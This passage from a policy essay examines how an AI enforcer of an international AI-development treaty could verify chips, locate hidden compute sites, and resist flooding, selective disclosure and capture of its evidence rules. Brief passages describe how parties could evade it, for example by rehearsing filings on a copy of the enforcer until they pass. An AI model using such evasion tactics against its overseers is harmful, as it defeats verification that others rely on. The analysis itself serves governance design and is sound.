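New chips should be easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document each time they transfer or store components, while inspectors check the factories and audit their inventories. Without those audits, the enforcer would have only the manufacturers' records.

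Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already tracks more than 100,000 of its data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool to show American auditors which chips they have and where. The tool covers a small part of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The auditors would also be relying on a tool built by the company that sold the chips.

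The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it had not yet become law.

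Legislators had trouble finding out whether such tracking was possible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, but had never said so in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. An enforcer that had to ask manufacturers what it could measure would face the same conflict of interest. Building its own prototype would help it find out what is possible.

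The bill also lets companies choose how to prove a chip's location. The options Infobae lists are site inspections, sworn declarations and signals from the chip itself. A sworn declaration is only another filing, so an enforcer would need some way to check it.

### Hidden sites and the states that find them

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 chips may look like a hotel or a supermarket from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively hides them.

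Small sites can still do a lot of computing. The draft treaty estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days and 10,000 just over one day. A state could therefore finish a banned run at a site that satellites would probably miss, and perhaps before a dispute over a suspicious image was settled.

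Sales records could narrow the search. Public data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Researchers have used public sources to confirm the locations of large data centres that hold only 15% of the chips.

The draft otherwise relies heavily on people and states. It would void contracts that stop staff from reporting violations, and offer asylum to staff who report them. It also provides for interviews with researchers, which seem manageable if its estimate of only about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies is right. The United States and China would conduct these interviews and supply the auditors placed in high-risk organisations. A variant on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It,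 Everyone Dies gives both jobs to a new international agency, which would make an enforcer depend less on the two states with the most at stake.

Under the draft, inspectors can carry out a challenge inspection of a suspected site only if the treaty's executive council approves it by consensus. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own territory. The host must also approve the inspectors. It then has 24 hours to let them in, while others may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

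The draft deliberately gives its technical body no intelligence service that could find these sites on its own, because such a service would be unprecedented and states already have strong reasons to watch one another. An enforcer built on this model could verify a site once someone had pointed to it, but it would depend on rival states for most of its leads.

### How many filings fifty checks can deter

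The enforcer can't check everything, but it may not need to. Suppose a false filing gains its sender an amount G if it succeeds. With probability p the enforcer catches it, and the sender loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected value of lying is (1 − p)G − pF, so honesty pays at least as well when

p(F + G) ≥ G, or p ≥ G / (F + G).

With G at $10 million and F at $90 million, the enforcer has to catch 10% of false filings to deter lying. If a check always reveals the truth, 50 randomly chosen checks are enough for 500 filings. If a check finds only 80% of lies, 50 checks are enough for 400.

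More filings weaken every check:

| Filings | Chance that one of 50 checks catches a false filing | Penalty needed | Average profit from lying if the penalty stays at $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | $90 million | none |
| 1,000 | 5% | $190 million | $5 million |
| 2,500 | 2% | $490 million | $8 million |
| 5,000 | 1% | $990 million | $9 million |

An interest group could hide one lie among thousands of accurate but pointless reports, none of which would draw a penalty. In the table, 4,500 of these reports raise the expected profit from the lie from zero to $9 million, so the group would gain as long as each cost less than $2,000. A language model could write many of them for far less. The extra reports would also make it easier for every other sender to lie, so groups that had no part in sending them could start submitting false filings too.

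Larger penalties can restore deterrence in theory, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and a state can refuse to pay or leave the treaty. Larger penalties also make the enforcer's errors more damaging. Suppose 2% of checks wrongly condemn an honest filing. If checks become ten times rarer and the penalty rises from $90 million to $990 million to compensate, the average cost to an honest sender hardly changes. But a small firm that might have survived the smaller penalty would not survive the larger one.

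For hidden sites, the condition is even harder to meet. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could each hold a secret cluster of chips, and inspectors choose 20 of them at random each year. If the country hides one cluster, they have a 2% chance of finding it that year, so the penalty would have to be 49 times the gain from a year of cheating. If the gain were a decisive military lead, there might be no penalty that large. Good intelligence would raise the odds by directing inspectors to the right buildings. The country could lower them by putting large cooling plants on harmless buildings, since each false lead inspectors followed would use up one of their 20 visits.

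Shortages like this already affect export controls on AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American agency that enforces these controls as so short of resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible.

### Wagner's information capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) coined the term "information capture" for using excessive information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. Her article *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* describes how American law encourages it. An agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A company that fails to raise an objection with the agency usually can't raise it in court later. Companies therefore have good reason to submit every objection in full technical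 detail.

The volume of information affects opponents as well as officials. A public-interest group with two scientists can't answer thousands of pages of engineering data, so it may drop out. The agency then hears mainly from one side and has to spend its time on that side's points. This can happen even if no company intends to overwhelm anyone.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) looked for this imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Industry also submitted more than 80% of the comments on the published proposals, while public-interest groups commented on about half of the rules. Most of the significant changes that followed weakened the rules.

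These figures are clearer evidence of one-sided participation than of overload. The EPA needed facts about factories that only their owners could supply, and some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. The number of contacts doesn't show how much of the information was excessive, or whether a shorter submission would have had the same effect.

### Reading everything without inspecting everything

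An AI enforcer could read 5,000 technical filings in less time than a human office needs to read one. It could also compare them and notice that an operator had declared one power figure to the treaty body and another to its electricity supplier. This would remove much of the exhaustion that Wagner describes.

Comparing documents could also restore some deterrence. In the example above, exposing 10% of false filings this way would be enough to deter lying without any visits. But a group that tested its filings on a copy of the enforcer could revise a false one until it no longer conflicted with the other documents. Only an inspection, or a record outside the group's control, could then expose it.

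Reading filings also creates work for inspectors. Suppose the enforcer wrongly finds 1% of 5,000 honest filings suspicious. Following up those 50 would use all 50 checks. Sensors can create even more work. If 10,000 chips each gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, the enforcer would receive about 1,100 an hour. Because a large training run needs many chips, the enforcer could respond only when many chips gave alarms together, but it might then miss a smaller run.

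The enforcer's ability to read submissions with little effort does not help opponents who drop out, unless they have capable AI systems too. The enforcer would still miss any measurements those opponents might have supplied.

A legal duty to act on reports can also recreate the overload. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports of illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the agency would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. These requirements would keep the agency from neglecting honest informants, but they could also let a group that produced many credible-looking reports decide how the agency spent its time.

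### Random audits, filing limits and priorities

Nobody can predict random audits, and an interest group can't steer them by making a rival look suspicious. But a group can dilute them by submitting many harmless filings. If the enforcer checks 50 of 5,000 filings at random, and 4,500 of the filings are harmless ones from a single group, about 45 of the checks will be spent on them.

The enforcer could instead divide its checks equally among parties. Suppose 100 parties make five filings each, and one of them then adds 4,500 more. If 50 checks are shared equally, each party gets half a check on average, so each filing from the other 99 still has a 10% chance of being checked. The extra filings make only their sender's own lies harder to catch. The enforcer could catch those by making each party pay for extra inspections in proportion to its extra filings, if there were enough trained inspectors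 to hire.

Audits also cost honest parties money. If a visit costs a party $200,000 in staff time and lost computing, a large company will barely notice, while a laboratory with a $1 million budget would lose a fifth of it. Reimbursing parties that pass would cost at most $10 million for 50 audits, which is small compared with the penalties in the example.

A limit on how many filings each party can make would stop the flood directly, but it would favour large groups. A state that controls 50 companies could file through all of them, while a small country with one foreign ministry would have a single allowance and might use it up before the most serious breach against it occurred. The limit would therefore have to count everyone under common control as one party, which requires the enforcer to know who controls whom. Exceptions for emergencies would help small parties, but would also give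 everyone a reason to call a filing an emergency.

A filing fee meant to deter padding would do less damage than one meant to signal honesty, because it could be much lower than the millions that signalling requires. With 500 genuine filings and 50 checks, a fee of $2,000 would make the 4,500-report flood unprofitable. But a flood of 1,000 would still leave the group with nearly $5 million, so the fee would have to reach about $20,000 to make padding unprofitable at any scale for a group hiding a single lie. A group with several lies to hide would tolerate a higher fee. The enforcer could waive the fee for each party's first few filings, provided it could stop large groups from splitting up to claim the waiver.

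Priority rules have the greatest effect on how many filings 50 checks can cover. Suppose 400 of 500 filings could gain a liar $1 million each, 90 could gain $10 million and ten could gain $100 million. With the penalty still at $90 million, the required chances of detection are about 1%, 10% and 53%. Checking each group at its own rate takes about 19 checks on average, while checking all 500 filings at the highest rate would take 263.

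This rule requires the enforcer to know what each filing is worth to its sender, and groups will try to make large stakes look small. They might split one large false claim into 20 minor ones. Priorities based on money would also neglect poor parties, since an accident that ruined a small country's fishing grounds might count for less than a month's delay at a large data centre. And if the enforcer never checked filings in the lowest category, people could lie in them freely.

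A workable scheme would probably check the largest claims most often, reserve some random checks for every party, however small, and reimburse parties whose claims pass. Keeping the random selection secret until inspectors arrived would matter more than keeping the rules secret, because groups that knew the odds of a check still wouldn't know which filings would escape one.

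## Rules on what parties must submit and how it is weighed

Penalties for false filings do not stop a party from submitting only the true results that help its case. A rival that ran 20 tests and submitted only the one that raised an alarm has not lied, and an inspector who checked the alarm would confirm it. To get the other 19 results, an enforcer needs completeness rules that make omission itself a breach.

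### Registering tests and handing over every result

A registration rule makes each party declare every test, and the measurement that will decide its result, before running it. If the enforcer accepts only registered tests and expects a result from every one, a party can't hide failed tests or pick the most favourable measurement afterwards.

This works only if the enforcer knows that nobody rehearsed the test. Rehearsal does little harm when errors are random, because an innocent facility that set off a false alarm yesterday is no more likely than before to set one off today. But some errors recur. Suppose the rival has 20 detectors of different designs, and each has a 5% chance of being one that always reacts to a particular innocent facility's cooling system. The rival can try all 20 in private and, if one gives an alarm, register a test with it. The registered alarm is then no better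 evidence than an alarm picked from 20 unregistered tests. The enforcer could prevent this by choosing the detector after the rival has registered the test.

Registration doesn't cover evidence that already exists. A satellite may have photographed a facility for months before a rival accuses the facility's owner. The enforcer needs to require the rival to hand over every image, including any that help the owner. It also needs to know how many images there are. It could require satellite operators to number their images in sequence and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the image. The enforcer would learn nothing about the contents until a dispute arose, but it would know how many images to ask for. It still couldn't ask for images from a satellite that a state kept secret.

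Medical researchers have widely ignored such duties. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Many registered trials also lack posted results. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened its results database in 2007, and *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found posted results for 36% of that year's trials, up from 8.7% to 24.5% for earlier years.

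An enforcer that refused to consider unregistered tests would give accusers a strong reason to register their tests, but it would also have to ignore an unregistered test that had found a real breach. A compromise would be to treat unregistered tests as tips, which could prompt an inspection but not justify a punishment.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. They collected the 55 large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, each with direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, while all 25 of the later ones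 were.

| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000, unregistered | Published in 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But other things also changed around 2000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so the later drugs weren't tested against stronger alternatives. Industry sponsorship was common in the later trials, but it would tend to produce more positive results, not fewer. Better-run trials should have made real benefits easier to detect.

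Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective drugs to test. Patients in the later trials may also have had better ordinary care, so a new drug would have had less benefit to add. Reporting standards tightened at the same time. Seven of the 30 earlier reports did not specify a main outcome, whereas every later one did.

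The most useful evidence about registration comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the 57% of the earlier period. This shows how much switching outcomes could have raised the earlier success rate, but it doesn't prove that the earlier researchers switched.

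Some of those 12 benefits were probably real. If none of the treatments did anything, a trial would need about 26 independent measures to have a 48% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

### Missing records, burdens of proof and reopened cases

Under a rule of adverse inference, the enforcer assumes that a missing record was unfavourable to whoever should have supplied it. This stops an operator from deleting a bad log and blaming a faulty meter. Suppose every violator deletes its power log, and 10% of compliant operators lose theirs by accident. A missing log then raises the probability of a breach from 30% to

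0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%.

If the enforcer closed every facility without a log, it would wrongly close 7% of all facilities because their meters had broken. Requiring a second, independent meter would reduce that to 0.7%, because only 1% of compliant operators would lose both records.

Before the enforcer counts a missing record against a facility's owner, it has to know that the record should exist and who is responsible for its loss. Otherwise, a rival could get an innocent owner's facility closed by disabling its meters, without submitting any evidence. If the enforcer can't tell who is responsible, it could treat the missing record as grounds for an inspection.

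A burden of proof settles who loses if neither side proves its case. In Shin's model of arbitration, it is better to place the burden on the party more likely to have evidence, which removes that party's reason to withhold the evidence. The owner should therefore bear the burden in disputes over what a declared facility was computing. The accuser has to bear it when the dispute is over whether a state has a secret site, because a state without one has no logs to produce. The enforcer also needs to know who controls which records, including those held by contractors, or an owner could escape the burden by storing its logs with one.

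Shifting the burden to owners also makes harassment cheap. If an accusation costs $2,000 to write and a full answer costs $200,000, a rival could spend $40,000 on 20 accusations and force owners to spend $4 million answering them. To limit this, the enforcer could require an answer only when the accuser's evidence raises the probability of a breach from 30% to at least 40%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

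Even with these rules, some omissions will be discovered only after a decision. If the enforcer can reopen cases, concealment becomes less profitable, because the group can't count on keeping what it won. Suppose a company gains $10 million for each year that a competitor's facility stays shut, and the images it withheld are discovered after two years. Reopening the case stops the gain but leaves the company with $20 million, so the enforcer must also be able to make it repay the money and pay a penalty.

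An AI enforcer could reopen cases more thoroughly than a human tribunal. If it had kept the old files, it could find every past decision that relied on the same source, add the missing records and judge each case again. But a new verdict can't undo a finished training run or rebuild a bombed data centre. And if losing parties could always reopen a case, they might hold back evidence for a second attempt. A sensible limit would be to reopen a case only for evidence that the other side concealed or that nobody could reasonably have found earlier.

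### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A party that must hand over every result may choose not to investigate. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can investigate whether their products are dangerous. Whatever firms already know, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms investigate more when they can stay silent about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

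Suppose developers don't know whether a new training method breaks a treaty's limits, and there is a 30% chance that it does. An accurate test costs $1 million. Proving compliance exempts a developer from inspections, which is worth $4 million to it, while the enforcer's response to a proven breach costs the developer $20 million. Only half of developers have the equipment to run the test, and outsiders don't know which half.

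If disclosure is voluntary, developers that can test will do so, because they expect to gain 0.7 × $4 million − $1 million, or $1.8 million. Those that find a breach stay silent, and the enforcer can't tell them apart from those that couldn't test. It puts the probability of a breach among silent developers at 46%, just below the level at which it would close them. If disclosure is compulsory, testing has an expected loss of $4.2 million, so no developer tests. The enforcer then loses the proof of compliance it would have had from 35% of developers, which would have let it concentrate its inspections on the rest. Developers in breach also don't find out, so they can't correct it.

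The simplest remedy is to make the test itself compulsory, but then the enforcer must know which tests are worth ordering. Another is to punish self-reported breaches less. In this example, developers would test under compulsory disclosure if reporting a breach cost them less than $6 million instead of $20 million. But they might then take less care to avoid breaches. Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule stops mattering if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whatever they knew. No firm could pay for a catastrophe, so full liability offers little help with the breaches that matter most.

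A duty to disclose research can reduce how much of it a party does. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, argues that a party does more research when nobody can see how much it has done, because a sceptical audience would otherwise suspect it of hiding failures. A disclosure duty removes this pressure. Whether the lost research matters depends on whether the party was doing too much or too little to begin with.

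### What an enforcer loses by shutting a group out

The people with a stake in a decision are often the ones who know the facts, so an enforcer that refused to hear from them could avoid slanted evidence but would often lose those facts too. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) point out in *Seeking Truth for Power* that a regulator can study how pollution spreads through groundwater on its own, but usually depends on firms to learn what risks their products pose and what it would cost to make them safer.

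Coglianese and colleagues compare an industry's silence to a collective action problem. Firms may all be better off if none tells the regulator about a cheap way to comply, but a single firm might gain by disclosing it. That firm is less likely to disclose it if its competitors will read what it said. They conclude that regulators should keep some of their dealings with firms confidential, even though openness helps the public hold regulators to account, and that it can be worth accepting some favouritism towards a firm that provides information. An enforcer could take complete records in confidence, but parties who aren't allowed to see that evidence can't respond to it.

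Tai argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that firms give a regulator information partly for the chance to influence it, so a regulator they can't influence will receive less research.

In a simplified example, policy lies on a scale where the public wants 0 and the industry wants 1. The industry's loss is $10 million times the squared distance between the final policy and 1. Each study costs the industry $500,000. Together, n studies move the regulator by k√n, where k is the effect of the first study, so each study has less influence than the one before. The industry keeps producing studies as long as the next one would reduce its loss by more than $500,000.

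| Regulator's starting position | Effect of the first study (k) | Studies the industry produces | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0 |

A regulator learns most when it is moderately resistant to industry influence. If nobody can influence it, it chooses the policy the public wants given existing knowledge, but learns nothing new. If it gives in immediately, it learns little, because the industry needs only one study to get everything it wants. A moderately resistant regulator does better still if it starts out opposed to the industry, because the industry must then supply more evidence to shift its position further. In the last row, the industry's influence exactly cancels the initial bias.

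Tai calls this harnessing, and recommends it over insulation where industry already has moderate influence. He would still ban bribery and other ways of gaining influence that produce no information. He admits that nobody could set the initial bias precisely, but argues that an imperfect bias can still leave the public better off.

His evidence is suggestive at best. Gary Gensler, who led the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission from 2009 to 2014, was more hostile to the financial industry than most regulators of the time. He reported about 475 meetings in five months. The industry won some compromises. For one kind of trade, Gensler wanted firms to consult at least five banks about the price, but the final rule required two at first and three later. The number of meetings shows how hard the industry tried to influence the commission, but not how much the commission learned or what firms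 would have told a friendlier chairman.

Parties that are prevented from influencing an enforcer in one way may also turn to a less informative one. Before 1946, American firms could rarely challenge a regulation on its merits, so they challenged the agency's legal authority instead. Tai notes that these challenges gave regulators little information about whether a policy was good. States that couldn't sway an enforcer with evidence might similarly dispute its jurisdiction.

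Tai's regulator changes its preferences, which an AI enforcer should never do. But the enforcer's default decision could have a similar effect. Under MIRI's rule, for example, operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, so evidence changes what the enforcer permits by changing what it believes. American law sometimes uses defaults this way too, through "hammer" provisions that impose a harsh standard on an industry if the regulator misses a deadline for writing its own. Tai warns that society should be able to live with the default for a while, because it sometimes takes effect.

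Harnessing fits disputes between states less well, because an enforcer that starts out hostile to an accused owner helps the rival that accused it, whereas a regulator that starts out hostile to an industry may still serve the public. A separate AI could perhaps be sceptical of both sides. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) models an agency whose policy preferences let it get better information from an outsider than a political leader could. An enforcer's designers could have the separate AI receive all submissions and demand more proof from whoever stood to gain, while another AI made the decisions.

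Slanted evidence can be worth hearing even if the enforcer handles it badly. Suppose the enforcer uses the detector from the earlier examples and closes a facility whenever the accuser shows an alarm, without asking how many tests the accuser ran. If the accuser ran ten, the enforcer makes mistakes in 28% of cases, compared with 30% if it ignores the accuser and leaves every facility open. If the accuser ran eleven or more, the enforcer does better to ignore it. So the enforcer should usually hear a group when nobody else has the facts and the group's slant is moderate or well understood. Shutting the group out is better if its slant is extreme and the enforcer can't correct for it, or if its submissions use up time that the enforcer needs for better sources.

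### Terrorism sanctions based on confidential evidence

States must freeze the assets of anyone on the UN Security Council's list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida, and bar them from travelling. Governments propose the names, often based on intelligence they won't publish. The people named can't respond before they are listed, so the committee that decides hears only one side.

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the list in 2001, and he challenged the European Union's freeze on his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU hadn't told him the evidence against him and he therefore couldn't defend himself. The EU then gave him a summary of the UN's reasons and kept the freeze in place. In its second Kadi judgment, in 2013, the court ruled against the EU again, holding that the authorities had to show their reasons were well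 founded rather than leave the listed person to disprove them. Judges could examine secret evidence without passing it on to him, but if the authorities didn't produce it, the court would decide without it.

These judgments put the burden of proof on the side that held the evidence. But they bound only the EU and left the Security Council's list unchanged. The Council had already created its own independent reviewer, the Ombudsperson, in 2009. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who asks governments for their evidence, usually interviews the petitioner, and recommends whether the name should stay. The committee can overrule a recommendation to remove a name, but the United Nations reported in 2024 that the committee had never done so.

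Malanjum (2024) reports in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that, of the 102 cases that had gone through the whole process, the committee granted 71 requests and refused 31, removing 66 people and 28 organisations. Success has become less common. The United Nations (2014) counted only three refusals in 43 completed cases, while the United Nations (2021) counted 23 in 88. Petitioners won six of the 14 cases completed between the 2021 report and Malanjum's letter.

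The overall success rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of listings were mistakes. People with strong cases may be more likely to petition. The Ombudsperson also asks whether the evidence justifies the listing today, so someone who has left a terrorist group can succeed without showing that the original decision was wrong. Still, Malanjum writes that once the petitioner has replied, the original evidence may turn out to be too weak to show there was ever a link to terrorism. Selective disclosure would have this effect, but honest mistakes would too.

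The review depends on governments to defend their listings. In the two cases Malanjum completed in the preceding six months, seven states never replied to requests for information, and others sent only an opinion. He argues that a state that wants to keep someone on the list must answer the petitioner's evidence or at least explain why the old reasons still hold. This requirement comes close to an adverse inference, but a state may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the case, such as protecting an informant. By then the office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified material.

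Since June 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's report instead of a summary, with only security-sensitive parts removed. Malanjum also proposed publishing edited reports on people who win removal, but recognised that governments might then share less. Coglianese and colleagues describe this conflict, and here the excluded party can lose access to its own money.

An AI enforcer could improve on this process by hearing the accused much earlier. One man who won removal from the list in August 2024 had waited 14 months for a decision on his petition. Malanjum also suspects that many listed people don't petition because they don't know they can. An enforcer could review each case at fixed intervals without waiting for a petition, though it would still need the accused person's side.

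### Who writes the rules of evidence

A group that influences decisions about which evidence counts, and how much, doesn't need to tamper with any file. In the running example, the operator's study kept one facility open by halving the likelihood ratio of one satellite image. A committee could instruct the enforcer to halve the ratio for every commercial satellite image, which would keep every facility in the same position open.

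The committee could have similar effects by shortening how long operators must keep their logs, or by controlling how engineers update the enforcer. If the engineers retrained it on old cases in which most accusers turned out to be lying, it would probably give accusers' claims less weight in general, and nobody could detect that change by reading its published rules.

Changing a rule can also be a better investment than winning a case. If the new weight for satellite images changed the outcome of ten cases a year, each worth $5 million to the group, one successful campaign would earn it $50 million a year. Tai concedes that an industry able to influence regulators may also influence the people who design the regulatory process, though he thinks elected leaders can sometimes resist pressure that officials can't.

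Appeals, the most familiar protection, work poorly against a bad rule because judges who apply the same weights to the same evidence will usually reach the same result. For an appeal to help, the judges would need the power to examine evidence that the rules excluded and to question the weights.

Outside reviewers could look for patterns across many cases, such as whether the excluded evidence would mostly have helped one state. They need protection from the parties they review. The Ombudsperson's mandate runs for three years at a time, currently until June 2027 according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, so the Council can end the reviews by not renewing it. Malanjum also complained that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN's administration and that a shortage of money was disrupting its interviews with petitioners.

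If the enforcer published its reasons, outsiders could notice that it had begun to discount commercial images. Publication would also help groups that rehearse their submissions on a copy of the enforcer, and it might expose confidential sources. Publishing the effects of a proposed rule before anyone votes on it could be more useful. The enforcer could judge the previous year's cases again under the new rule and list the verdicts that changed. If 18 of 20 changes favoured the same state, the other states would know this before they voted. A group could get around this by proposing a rule that would matter only in a case it expected to face later.

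The parties could also divide control, so that no rule changes without the consent of states with opposed interests. If every party has a veto, a captured rule is hard to introduce but equally hard to remove, because whoever benefits from it can block the change. If a majority is enough, a coalition can rewrite the rules against everyone else. The parties could instead require unanimity for rules that exclude evidence and a majority for rules that admit more of it. This isn't neutral either, since admitting anonymous tips, for example, would help accusers. But admitting too much evidence is easier to correct than excluding too much, because the enforcer can give weak evidence little weight once it has received it.

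These protections take time, and a site with 10,000 advanced chips could finish a banned training run in just over a day. In an emergency, the enforcer would have to act first and let the owner answer afterwards. The first Kadi judgment accepted this for asset freezes, because a warning would let people move their money. If a three-day pause costs an innocent owner $1 million and a missed breach costs $100 million, the enforcer should order the pause whenever the probability of a breach is above about 1%.

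Almost any accusation would meet that threshold. A rival that could renew the pause every three days would cost the owner about $120 million a year without proving anything, so the pause should lapse unless the rival produces new evidence. Emergency changes to the rules of evidence should also lapse. Otherwise, a group that persuaded the parties to admit anonymous tips during one crisis could use them in every later case.
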